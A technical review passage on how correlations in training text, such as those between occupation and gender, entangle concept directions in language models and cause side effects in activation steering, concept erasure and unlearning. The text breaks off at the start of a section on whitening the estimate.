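# How correlations in training data entangle concept directions and cause side effects in steering, erasure and unlearning

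## Concept directions and the three ways of editing them

A large language model represents each piece of text it processes as a long list of numbers. Many concepts, such as sentiment, gender and the truth of a statement, correspond at least roughly to directions in the space of these lists. Moving the numbers along a concept's direction strengthens the concept, and moving them the opposite way weakens it. Researchers edit what a model represents in three main ways. Activation steering adds a direction while the model runs, concept erasure removes a concept from the internal numbers, and unlearning changes the model itself so that it loses some body of knowledge. All three tend to change more than intended. One suspected cause is that concepts usually appear together with other concepts in the text models learn from.

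Occupation and gender are the usual example of correlated concepts. In Bias in Bios, a collection of online biographies, women make up 90.9% of the nurses and 21.1% of the comedians. Models pick up such proportions. *How far can bias go?* (2024) reports a strong correlation between the gender split of occupations in Dolma, an open collection of training text, and the split in what the base model OLMo 7B writes. Pushing a model towards "nurse" might therefore also push it towards "female".

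An, Baumler and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, studied a closely related question in four open models. They derived a female–male direction from nine pairs of words such as "she" and "he", then wrote short texts that named a person, gave an occupation and named the person again. The second mention of the name lay further towards female along that direction after a stereotypically feminine occupation, and further towards male after a stereotypically masculine one. The probability of the answer "female" shifted the same way. But the prompt stated the occupation, and a model could reasonably infer from the statistics that a nurse called Robin is probably a woman even if it represented occupation and gender in separate directions.

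Word counts in the training text also don't determine the gender that a model assigns. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) prompted successive versions of OLMo 3 to write stories about workers without specifying their gender. The odds of a female character rose with each stage of training after the base model, reaching 3.14 times the base model's odds, although the fine-tuning text they examined had only 7.7% more female words than male ones. The base model's occupational stereotypes persisted through every stage.

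### Activations and directions

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. A stack of layers then updates these vectors in turn, using information from the surrounding tokens. The vector that a layer computes for a token is called an activation, and the space of these vectors, which often has more than a thousand dimensions, is called the activation space. A concept direction is a vector in that space along which the model represents more or less of a concept.

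The claim that concepts have such directions is the linear representation hypothesis. It goes back to word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version, in which every feature that a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version has clear counterexamples, such as the circle in which language models arrange the days of the week. The weak version is hard to refute because it allows for features that are not directions.

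Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim of linearity limited to one model, one layer, one feature and one set of test inputs. The choice of feature can matter a lot, as in their example of a small model that learned the board game Othello from records of play. Linear classifiers applied to its activations distinguished black stones from white ones with 62 to 75% accuracy, but accuracy reached 99% when they distinguished "my" stones from "yours".

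If u is a concept direction of length 1, the reading of that concept in an activation h is the dot product h · u, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The overlap between two directions u and w is their cosine similarity, (u · w) / (‖u‖ ‖w‖), where ‖u‖ is the length of u. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions usually have a cosine similarity within about 0.03 of zero, so a value of 0.3 is unlikely to be due to chance.

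Concept directions may also overlap when the concepts are uncorrelated in the training text. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes the superposition hypothesis, according to which a network represents far more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions.

### Finding a direction

The commonest recipe is the difference of means. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, used it to find a direction for a user's expertise. They wrote one set of sentences in which the speaker is an expert ("I've studied this topic in depth for years") and another in which the speaker is a novice, ran both through a model, and averaged the activations of each set at one layer. Subtracting the novice average μ⁻ from the expert average μ⁺ gives the direction:

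v = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets have in common and leaves every difference between them in v, intended or not. Many researchers therefore use matched pairs, because, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the subtraction removes everything that the members of a pair share. If the members also differ in length or tone, that difference stays in v along with the target concept.

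The alternative is a probe, a simple classifier or regression that predicts the concept from activations. A logistic-regression probe fits the flat boundary that best separates examples with the concept from examples without it, and its direction is perpendicular to that boundary. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) describes a case in which this direction differs from the difference of means. In that case, truth has one direction in the model, and an unrelated feature has another that is not at right angles to it. If the unrelated feature varies independently of truth in the examples, its contribution averages out of the difference of means, which still points along truth. The probe's direction tilts away from the unrelated feature because this classifies the examples better.

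The tilt can matter a lot when the direction is used for editing and not just for reading. In the same work, directions derived from statements about cities were added to the activations of false statements about Spanish vocabulary. The effect was measured on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels false statements as true as confidently as it does true ones.

| Model | Difference of means | Logistic-regression probe |
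|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.77 | 0.13 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 0.58 | 0.55 |

The gap nearly vanishes in the larger model, so it is not a general rule. Still, an accurate probe shows only that information is present in the activations, and later computation may not use it. In the extreme case, a probe relies heavily on a direction, but changing the activation along it barely changes the network's output. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) calls such a direction "dead weight".

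### Steering, erasure and unlearning

Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activation at some layer while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original activation, h′ is the edited one, and α is the strength of the push; a negative α weakens the concept. Fuentes and Mueller applied this to a hiring task in which models accepted or rejected résumés for an IT job. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, accepted 49.6% of the résumés without steering, 74.6% with a push towards expertise and 24.8% with a push away from it. Fuentes and Mueller leave v at its original length, while Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, rescale it to length 1 and adjust the push to suit the layer, so equal values of α may not be comparable between the two studies.

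The formula also gives the immediate effect on every other concept. Take two directions of length 1, u for "nurse" and w for "female", with a cosine of 0.3, and push by 5 along u. The new reading of "female" is

(h + 5u) · w = h · w + 5 (u · w) = h · w + 1.5

so it rises by 1.5 whatever it was before. At a cosine of 0 it would not move, and at −0.3 it would fall by 1.5. This much is exact, but it holds only at the layer of the edit. It does not give the change in the words that the model eventually produces.

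Concept erasure changes activations so that a classifier, usually a linear one, can no longer recover a concept from them. The simplest version subtracts the component along the concept's direction. A developer might use erasure to stop a system that screens biographies from using gender. If part of the difference between the activations for nurses and surgeons lies along the gender direction, erasure also removes that part.

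Unlearning changes the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and applies to every input. The editor chooses a forget set, such as passages from the Harry Potter books, an example discussed in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), and tries to remove its influence while keeping performance on a retain set of everything else. Retraining from scratch without the forget set would do this exactly, but, as *The Unseen Threat* (2026) notes, it usually costs too much, so practical methods adjust the existing weights. Many of these methods never compute a concept direction, but the geometry can still affect them if the knowledge to forget and the knowledge to keep are represented in the same parts of activation space.

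### Three things called entanglement

Papers on all these methods describe concepts as "entangled", but they use the word to mean different things. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, uses it for directions that are not at right angles, with gender and profession as the example. This overlap is a property of the model, but Braun adds that some of it may come from the concepts themselves, since toxic text usually has negative sentiment and a model that kept the two wholly apart would miss that relationship.

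Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, address steering vectors that are entangled with a confound, such as the topic or style of the examples used to build them. This is contamination, meaning an error in estimating the vector. They produced it deliberately by drawing about 90% of their examples from one cluster of topics. They then estimated a vector for the target concept using a method closely related to the difference of means, and its cosine with the topic direction was 0.849. Labels can also contaminate a vector. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines vectors built by contrasting a model's correct answers with its mistakes. When the mistakes fall mostly on one answer, the vector picks up a preference for the other.

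In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) use "entanglement" in another sense. They steer a model on one safety behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, test it on the others, and call the unintended changes entanglement. This report calls it coupling, meaning a measured change in one behaviour when someone steers another, whatever the cause. Ong and colleagues steer one behaviour at five strengths and measure coupling as the slope of a judge's score for a second behaviour against steering strength.

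Someone who looks only at an estimated direction can easily mistake contamination for overlap between concepts in the model. Suppose that "nurse" and "female" are at right angles in the model, each of length 1, and that an activation contains one unit of each concept that applies. A researcher estimates "nurse" by subtracting the average activation for other people from the average for nurses, using texts in which 90% of the nurses and 50% of the other people are women. The difference contains one unit of "nurse" and 0.4 of a unit of "female". The estimated direction has a cosine of 0.4/√1.16, or about 0.37, with "female", so moving an activation 5 units along it raises the reading of "female" by almost 1.9.

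Coupling need not follow from either, because a reading inside the model can differ from the model's final behaviour. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) gives an example from models that take both images and text. When shown workers with no visible face and asked to guess their gender, the models answered "male" for some occupations even though their middle layers leaned female.

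There are three competing explanations for side effects. The first is that correlated text gives the model overlapping concept directions, so even a perfect estimate of the "nurse" direction would include some of the "female" direction. The second is that the overlap comes from the examples used to find the direction, and the model itself may represent the concepts separately. The third is that the layers after the edit turn a change along one direction into changes in many behaviours, regardless of how much the directions overlap.

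Each cause implies a different remedy. If the overlap is in the model, the editor has to change the training text or the model's weights, or accept a trade-off between the two concepts. If the overlap is in the examples, balancing them or filtering the estimate should be enough, and takes far less work. If the later layers are responsible, neither remedy will do much, and anyone steering the model has to measure or predict how those layers transform the edit.

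## First view: correlated text gives the model overlapping directions

The first explanation is easiest to check in word vectors, because researchers can calculate their geometry directly from text. A word-vector model such as word2vec gives each word one fixed vector and learns these vectors only from which words occur near which others. Any systematic overlap between two directions must therefore come from co-occurrence. Language models are much more complicated. If the superposition hypothesis is right, they also represent more concepts than they have dimensions, which can make overlap between correlated concepts useful.

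### Gender and occupation in word vectors

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied a public word2vec model trained on Google News articles, which represents 3 million words and phrases as 300-dimensional vectors. They subtracted the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" and measured how far each occupation lay along the resulting direction. "Homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" lay furthest towards "she", and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" furthest towards "he". Ten crowd workers judged whether each occupation was stereotypically female or male. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the occupations' positions, where 1 would mean the same order. A second model, trained with a different algorithm (GloVe) on text from a web crawl, ordered the occupations similarly (rank correlation 0.81 with the first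 model), so the pattern is not specific to news writing or word2vec.

Gender also linked words whose definitions are unrelated. "Receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football", and by Bolukbasi and colleagues' measure, gender accounted for 67% of its similarity to "softball".

The overlap was small on average. Bolukbasi and colleagues combined ten word pairs, such as "she" and "he" or "woman" and "man", to get a more reliable gender direction. The absolute cosine between this direction and an occupation's vector averaged 0.08 over 327 occupations. Two random directions in 300 dimensions average about 0.046, so the average overlap was less than twice what chance would produce. The ordering of the occupations is better evidence than the size of the overlap, because chance would not sort them by stereotype.

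The vector for "nurse" lies nearer to female words than to male ones because it depends on all the contexts in which "nurse" appears, and "nurse" shares more of these with female words. "Male nurse" is several times as common in text as "female nurse", presumably because writers tend to leave out what readers already assume, so counting these phrases would give the wrong answer. Predicting the angle between two word vectors requires the whole table of co-occurrences.

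### From co-occurrence to directions

Let P_i be the probability of word i, and P_ij the probability that words i and j appear within the same short stretch of text. If the two words had nothing to do with each other, P_ij would equal P_i P_j. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, solved the training of a close approximation to word2vec exactly. The final vectors depend only on the statistics of the text and the training settings, and they come from a table with one entry for each pair of words:

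M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)

The entry is 0 for two words that co-occur as often as expected by chance, 1 if they co-occur three times as often, and −1 if they do so a third as often. For moderate departures from chance, the entry is close to the pointwise mutual information, log(P_ij / P_i P_j).

The model learns the top eigenvectors of this table. An eigenvector is a pattern of scores, one for each word. Multiplying it by M only rescales it, by a factor called the eigenvalue. Patterns with large eigenvalues account for most of the structure in the table. One such pattern might give positive scores to words about sport and negative scores to words about government. A model with 300 dimensions keeps the 300 strongest patterns, and a word's coordinate in each dimension is its score in that pattern times the square root of the eigenvalue's size. If the model has enough dimensions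 and M has no large negative eigenvalues, the dot product of the vectors for words i and j is M_ij.

So the overlap between two words' vectors reflects their co-occurrence almost by construction. Explaining the overlap between concept directions takes another step, because a direction such as "female" is a difference between word vectors. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) take this step in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, using a simple model of language. Every word has a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or female, with values +1 and −1. In the simplest version, attribute k multiplies the chance that two words co-occur by 1 + s_k if they agree on it and by 1 − s_k if they differ. The attributes act independently, so the factors multiply. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and each attribute then has its own eigenvector in the resulting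 matrix.

Korchinski and colleagues work through an example with two attributes, royalty with strength s₁ and gender with strength s₂. Up to a common scale, the word vectors are:

| Word | Shared part | Royalty | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | 1 | −√s₁ | −√s₂ |
| woman | 1 | −√s₁ | +√s₂ |
| king | 1 | +√s₁ | −√s₂ |
| queen | 1 | +√s₁ | +√s₂ |

In the familiar analogy, "woman" minus "man" equals "queen" minus "king". This difference is nonzero only in the gender column, and "king" minus "man" is nonzero only in the royalty column, so the two directions are at right angles. If the model had two dimensions instead of three, and royalty were the stronger attribute, the gender column would disappear and "man" and "woman" would get the same vector.

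Independence is what gives the right angle, and it can fail in two ways that have different consequences. Korchinski and colleagues do not work out either, but their equations extend to both. Replace royalty with "nursing", and suppose that nursing words attract female words in text: "ward" and "midwife" turn up near "she" and "her" more often than the separate effects of the two attributes would predict. In the original model, the logarithm of co-occurrence is a constant plus a sum of terms γ_k a_k b_k, where a_k and b_k are the two words' values for attribute k and γ_k is its strength on the logarithmic scale. The attraction adds a cross term, γ₁₂(a₁b₂ + a₂b₁). The cosine between the nursing and female directions is then

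γ₁₂ / √(γ₁γ₂)

If the two attributes are equally strong and the cross term is 0.3 times as strong as either, the cosine between their directions is 0.3. The vectors can reproduce the co-occurrence table only at this angle, so more dimensions would not reduce the cosine, and the first view is exactly right in this case.

Alternatively, the attributes might act independently on co-occurrence but be correlated across the vocabulary, with most nursing words also being female words. Korchinski and colleagues come close to this case when they delete all but 15% of the vocabulary, but they choose the remaining words at random, so the attributes stay uncorrelated and the analogies survive. If two equally strong attributes instead have a correlation of ρ across the vocabulary, the eigenvectors no longer match the attributes. One follows "nursing plus female", with an eigenvalue proportional to 1 +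 ρ, and the other follows "nursing minus female", with an eigenvalue proportional to 1 − ρ. A model with enough dimensions for both patterns still has two directions at right angles, but a model with room for only one keeps the sum. "Nursing" and "female" then become a single direction, and a male nursing word gets the same vector as a female word from some other field. Adding dimensions would remove this kind of overlap, because it is caused by having too few.

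Directions that come from the whole co-occurrence table are hard to change by deleting a few entries. Korchinski and colleagues took co-occurrence counts from Wikipedia and set the entries for matched pairs such as "king" and "queen" to zero, yet the analogies were almost as accurate as before. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, removed every sentence that mentioned two months. The vectors for the months still lay in a circle, at least in models with a moderate number of dimensions, because the months also co-occur with many other words that vary with the season. Neither group tried this with gender and occupation. If the same logic applies, deleting the sentences that call a nurse "she" would leave most of the overlap intact, and developers would have to change far more of the training text to fix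 it.

### The same statistics in language models

Some of this geometry reappears in large language models, and the circle of months is the best-studied case. How often two months appear together depends mainly on the time between them, so January co-occurs more with December and February than with August. Karkada and colleagues (2026) prove that a co-occurrence table with this symmetry must produce a closed loop, and they derive the loop's shape. The predicted shape matches word vectors from Wikipedia and the internal representations of a language model.

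Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, did something similar for categories. They used WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy of categories, and found that words closer together in the hierarchy co-occur more often. From this they predicted that the leading components of the word vectors would separate broad categories first and finer ones later. For organisms, one component should split plants from animals, and the next ones should split birds from fish and flowers from trees. The pattern appeared in word2vec and in the vectors that Gemma 2B, a small language model, uses to score each candidate for the next word. Those vectors are the part of a language model most like word2vec, since each word has one vector that doesn't depend on context. The match is therefore weaker evidence about activations in the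 middle layers, where most steering takes place.

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied the middle layers of two OLMo models, whose training text is public, so they could count the words in it. They tested facts such as which instrument a musician plays. For each kind of fact, they fitted a linear map from the model's activation for the subject ("Miles Davis") to its activation just before the answer ("trumpet"). They then used the map to edit the subject's activation so that the model would give a different answer, such as "guitar". The share of edits that worked had a correlation of 0.82 with how often the subjects and answers of that kind of fact appeared together in the training text, but only 0.66 with the frequency of the subjects alone and 0.59 with that of the answers alone.

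Edits also seemed to become reliable above a threshold. In OLMo 7B, once the pairs in a relation co-occurred more than about 1,000 times on average, over 90% of edits typically worked, even early in training. For the smaller OLMo 1B, the threshold was about 4,000. Stars and their constellations co-occurred only about 21 times on average. OLMo 7B still named the right constellation 84% of the time when given a few examples, but only 44% of the edits worked, so it evidently recalled many of these facts in a way the linear map did not capture.

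Measures of linearity also helped estimate how often answer words occurred in training text. A regression fitted on OLMo with these measures was accurate to within a factor of ten in 65% of cases for another model, GPT-J, compared with 42% without them. But it was barely better than a simple baseline at estimating how often a subject and its answer co-occurred.

This is good evidence that co-occurrence affects which relations a language model represents linearly, but much weaker evidence for the first view, which is about the angles between directions. A relation can be linear even if its direction is at right angles to all the others. Merullo and colleagues also studied only factual relations. They explicitly excluded occupation and gender, because "pilot" does not map to "man" in the way that "France" maps to "Paris".

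### When overlap is noise and when it helps

The second half of the case concerns the shortage of dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to squeeze a list of features into fewer numbers and then reconstruct the list. Most features were zero most of the time, as most concepts are absent from most sentences. In one experiment, five features of unequal importance had to fit into two dimensions:

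- When the features were usually active, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and ignored the rest.
- When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs, with the members of a pair pointing in opposite directions.
- When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.

In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions have a cosine of 0.31 and the others −0.81. Activating one feature therefore produces false readings of the other four. The network removes them by adding a negative offset (a bias), which cancels small positive readings, and then applying a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. This works as long as two features are rarely active together. Elhage and colleagues call the false readings interference and describe them as a drawback outweighed by the benefit of storing more features.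 Large models can keep interference low because the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit into a space grows exponentially with its number of dimensions.

Elhage and colleagues warn that superposition can make cosine similarity misleading, since unrelated features may end up with positive dot products. Their experiments suggest that a network separates correlated concepts when it can. The networks tended to place correlated features at right angles if there was room and side by side if there was less, and sometimes merged them.

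Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, argue that this account leaves something out, because real features are correlated in much richer ways than those in the toy models. They use the same kind of network, an autoencoder, which compresses its input and then reconstructs it. If feature i has the value f_i and the direction w_i, the network's reconstruction of it is

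f̂_i = ReLU( ‖w_i‖² f_i + Σ_{j≠i} (w_i · w_j) f_j + b_i )

The first term is the signal, which is feature i's own contribution to its reconstruction. The sum is the interference, which comes from every other active feature in proportion to its overlap with w_i. The last term, b_i, is the bias. If the other features are unrelated to feature i, the interference is noise. But if feature j is usually active when feature i is, a positive overlap between them adds to the reconstruction when feature i is active, so the interference helps reconstruct feature i.

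Take two features that always appear together, each with the value 1. To store them at right angles, a network needs two dimensions and two directions of length 1. It can instead store both in one dimension, along the same direction, with length 1/√2. Each feature is then reconstructed as exactly 1, with ½ coming from its own signal and ½ from the other feature's interference. This solution uses half the dimensions, and the squared lengths add up to 1 instead of 2. But when only one feature is present, the network wrongly reconstructs both at ½.

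The example also shows why two common conditions favour overlap. A tight bottleneck, with far fewer dimensions than features, favours solutions that need fewer dimensions. Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, favours solutions with short directions. A network that stores d features separately and filters out the interference needs directions of length about 1, so their squared lengths add up to about d. If it instead relies on the correlations and projects everything onto the m strongest shared patterns, the total is m. With d = 10,000 features and m = 200 dimensions, the second solution has a fiftieth of the squared weight.

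This works well only if a few shared patterns account for most of the variation in the data. Prieto and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that text is roughly like this, and they tested the idea on WikiText-103, a dataset of Wikipedia text. They took its 10,000 most frequent words, leaving out common function words, and split the text into blocks of 20 lines or paragraphs. They represented each block as a list of 10,000 ones and zeros that recorded which of those words appeared in it. They used about 1.6 million blocks for training and 180,000 for testing. Using words helps because each word is one feature, so the features are known in advance, unlike those in a language model.

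With 200 dimensions, words with similar meanings formed clusters, such as sports, proper names and verbs. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay, as their argument predicts. In a model with 1,000 dimensions, the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order. No two months had directions at right angles, but a linear readout could still recover which months were in a block, explaining 98% of the variation.

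The word "Christmas" is an example of this mechanism. When it was the only word in the input, the network reconstructed it at only about 0.2, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction. The rest had to come from related words such as "December" and "day", and interference improved the reconstruction in 81% of the test blocks that contained "Christmas". When all the months appeared together, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancelled out, so a list of months did not make the network falsely reconstruct "Christmas".

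Reconstructing rarer words depended more on context. The network could barely reconstruct "Beatles" and the band members' surnames on their own, but in context it explained more than half of their variation. When the usual context appeared without the word, the ReLU and a negative bias suppressed most of the false reading. The network therefore used both filtering and helpful interference, sometimes on the same word. In a model with 800 dimensions, a linear readout could recover the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 needed a nonlinear one.

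The two accounts have different implications for editing. If overlap is only noise, separating two directions should do the model little harm. But if the model depends on "December" to recover "Christmas", pushing along "December" should also raise "Christmas", and making the two directions orthogonal would remove overlap the model uses. Prieto and colleagues did not edit their networks this way, so these effects are still only inferred from the geometry.

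### More dimensions, less overlap

In Prieto and colleagues' networks, features overlapped less as the number of dimensions grew. They made an artificial dataset of twelve features with the same circular correlations as the months, and kept those correlations fixed while varying the number of dimensions. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle. Between six and ten, it arranged them in pairs pointing in opposite directions, as in Elhage and colleagues' networks, and with twelve it gave each feature its own dimension. On the Wikipedia text, different groups of words separated at different network sizes. The directions for the months were nearly at right angles to one another at a size where the first ten Roman numerals still lay in an ordered arrangement.

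It is hard to know whether a language model would give gender and occupation overlapping directions. Its activations have thousands of dimensions, but nobody knows how many features they have to represent. Prieto and colleagues attribute the result for "Beatles" to such words being too rare to get nearly independent dimensions. Gender is one of the most common distinctions in English text, so by the same reasoning a language model might well give it its own direction.

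Word2vec and autoencoders, the two halves of the case for the first view, behave differently when there are enough dimensions to keep concepts separate. In word2vec, the dot products have to match the co-occurrence table, so concepts that tend to occur together overlap however many dimensions there are. An autoencoder only has to reconstruct its input, and with enough dimensions it does this best by keeping everything separate. A language model scores candidates for the next word by dot products, like word2vec, but it also has to store many facts about the context and retrieve them later, which is more like an autoencoder. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, makes the general point that an observed arrangement has to be interpreted in light of the training objective and the feature statistics. The mathematical limits on how many features fit into a space do not predict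 which arrangement training will produce. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) partly predicts it for the simplest toy models, but under assumptions that suit those models.

Image models offer some evidence that training can reduce overlap. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) found that the directions for different visual concepts had an average similarity of 0.32 in an untrained network but only 0.09 to 0.12 in trained ones. The paper argues that a model needs directions at right angles to handle new combinations of familiar concepts. Language models also have to handle unusual combinations, such as male nurses, so training may reduce overlap in them too. Whether this effect is stronger than that of correlations in the text is an open question.

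### Structure without correlation

Directions can also have a meaningful arrangement when the training data contain no correlations. In one of Prieto and colleagues' experiments, a network had to add pairs of whole numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. In another, a network had to give the compass direction from one American city to another, using the 1,000 largest cities. Each pair appeared only once in the data, so no number or city appeared with any other more often than expected by chance. The directions for the numbers still formed circles, and those for the cities formed a map.

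Prieto and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two kinds of feature. Presence-coding features record whether something is there, such as the word "cat", while value-coding features record a quantity, such as a city's longitude. If a task requires longitude and latitude, the network will represent both, and plotting the cities along those two directions produces a map. To check that the networks used these values, the researchers kept only the value-coding directions in one test and removed only those directions in another.

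| Condition | Accuracy on compass directions | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 97.9% | 100% |
| Only the value-coding directions kept | 93.2% | 94.0% |
| Only the value-coding directions removed | 22.4% | 3.1% |

Related directions for two concepts in a language model therefore don't show that correlated text caused the relationship, because the model may need it for some computation. Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether the arrangement of directions matches which concepts occur together in the data. This is possible in their small networks but harder in a language model.

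An earlier post, Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, goes further and argues that superposition and correlations between features cannot explain where the directions lie. (An SAE, or sparse autoencoder, is a network trained to rewrite activations as a few active features from a large dictionary.) The post's main example is that the days of the week form a circle in the right order. That example now looks weaker, because Prieto and colleagues, and Karkada and colleagues in a 2026 paper, derive ordered circles from correlations alone. But the post also points to the rich structure in maps of SAE features, which the newer work only partly explains.

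### How much overlap to expect by chance

The absolute cosine between two random directions in n dimensions averages about √(2/(πn)), so it shrinks as n grows. A cosine near zero between "nurse" and "female" would therefore be weak evidence that a language model had learned to separate the two concepts. Earlier work reported right angles in how language models arrange categories and their subdivisions. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that these right angles follow trivially from the number of dimensions, and finds that they also appear in settings where they should not.

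Random directions are not always the right baseline, so a cosine far above chance does not necessarily support the first view. The untrained image network had an average similarity of 0.32 between concepts, far above what random directions in hundreds of dimensions would give, although it had learned nothing from any data. An untrained network still passes its inputs through the same architecture, and the inputs themselves have features in common. Word vectors have a similar problem. In the Google News model, both "male" and "female" lie on the female side of the gender direction, so a word's position relative to zero means less than its position relative to other words. Showing that a language model got an overlap from its training text would require comparing the overlap with that of the same network before training, or of one trained on text without the correlation.

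### From small models to language models

Prieto and colleagues also trained a two-layer transformer, the type of network used in language models, and found the same clusters and the same circle of months. However, they trained it to list the words that had appeared so far, which is close to the autoencoder's task and quite different from a language model's task of predicting the next word. They acknowledge that their setup does not capture the full richness of a language model's representations.

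The word-vector theory is also about words rather than concepts. A language model can represent the nurse in one sentence as a man and the nurse in another as a woman, which word2vec cannot do. Pairwise co-occurrence probably still has a large influence on the language model's representations. Karkada and colleagues' 2026 paper cites evidence that language models learn such simple statistics first and more complicated ones later. But the later learning could separate two concepts that began close together, and we cannot tell from the word-vector theory or the small autoencoders how often this happens.

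Braun connects the old analogies between gender and profession to a newer finding that steering a language model towards positive sentiment also makes it refuse fewer harmful requests. The analogies are evidence about geometry, but the drop in refusals is a change in behaviour that could also come from the examples used to derive the sentiment direction or from the layers after the edit. The most direct test of the first view would be to train otherwise identical language models on texts in which two concepts are correlated to different degrees, then measure the angle between the two concepts' directions. None of the studies described here did this for a pair such as occupation and gender.

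## Second view: the overlap comes from the examples used to find a direction

Researchers must estimate the "nurse" and "female" directions in a language model from example texts before they can measure the overlap between them. Biographies of nurses are mostly biographies of women, so a "nurse" direction estimated from them is shifted towards "female", regardless of the angle between the model's own directions. On the second view, this shift accounts for most of the measured overlap. The overlap would still follow the statistics of ordinary text, as the first view predicts, because researchers often take their examples from the same kinds of text that models learn from.

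### What a difference of means contains

Suppose that an activation is a sum of concept directions:

h = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + noise

Here b is the part that all activations share, d_k is the direction of concept k, and z_k is 1 if the concept applies to the text and 0 if it doesn't. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, build artificial activations in much the same way.

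The average activation of a set of texts is then b plus each direction times the share of texts with that concept. If this share is p_k⁺ in the set with the target concept and p_k⁻ in the set without it, the difference of means is

v = Σ_k (p_k⁺ − p_k⁻) d_k

The shared part b cancels out. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) observed this in practice in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* They found that activations in Gemma 2 2B have large components present for any prompt, and that the subtraction removes them. The target concept applies to every text in one set and none in the other, so its direction enters v with a weight of 1. Every other concept enters with a weight equal to the difference in its frequency between the two sets. These weights don't depend on the angles between the directions, so v can mix concepts that the model represents at right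 angles.

Let a be the direction for "nurse" and g the direction for "female", each of length 1 and at right angles. Suppose that 90% of the nurses in the examples and 20% of the people in the comparison set are female, which is close to the shares for nurses and comedians in Bias in Bios. Then

v = a + 0.7g

The length of v is √1.49 ≈ 1.22, and its cosine with g is 0.7/1.22 ≈ 0.57. Someone who rescales v to length 1 and pushes by 5 adds 4.1 units of "nurse" and 2.9 units of "female". If they judged by the angle alone, they would report a large overlap even though the model has none.

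Smaller gaps add up. If ten other concepts each have a gap of 0.3 and all the directions are at right angles to each other, v has a cosine of only 0.22 with each of the ten, but its cosine with the target falls to 0.73. A researcher who checks one suspected confound at a time could miss most of the contamination.

The formula also shows which mistakes in the examples change the direction of v. Moving a share e of each set into the other only shortens v, multiplying it by 1 − 2e. Replacing some of the examples with pairs for a second behaviour turns v, because it adds that behaviour's direction. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) reports that in language models, too, examples of another behaviour systematically turned the steering vector, while random or mislabelled examples did not. A more robust way of computing the averages partly corrected the direction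 when the two behaviours were uncorrelated or opposed, but the results were less clear when they were correlated, as "nurse" and "female" are.

### Balancing the examples

The simplest remedy is to make "female" equally common in both sets. Its gap is then 0, and the difference of means is exactly a. The rate could be 50% in both sets or 90% in both, since only the gap matters.

Ekin and Gandelsman (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering*, steer an image generator by changing the vectors that represent its prompt. When their examples paired young women with old men, the resulting age direction also changed the person's gender. They got a cleaner direction from balanced pairs such as "a young person" and "an old person". But they also averaged only the vectors for the words "young" and "old", and they illustrate the improvement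 with example images, so it is hard to tell how much balancing helped.

Balancing can mean discarding a lot of data. Among 1,000 nurse biographies with the proportions in Bias in Bios, about 91 are of men, so a half-and-half set can have at most 182. In small sets, gaps can reappear by chance. With 50 texts in each set, a concept that applies to half of all texts will typically have a gap of about 0.1 even if it is unrelated to the target. Matched pairs avoid these chance gaps for any attribute that the two texts in each pair share. Researchers can balance only the confounds they have thought of, and Xenos and colleagues warn that hidden imbalances can remain after deliberate balancing.

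### Whitening the estimate

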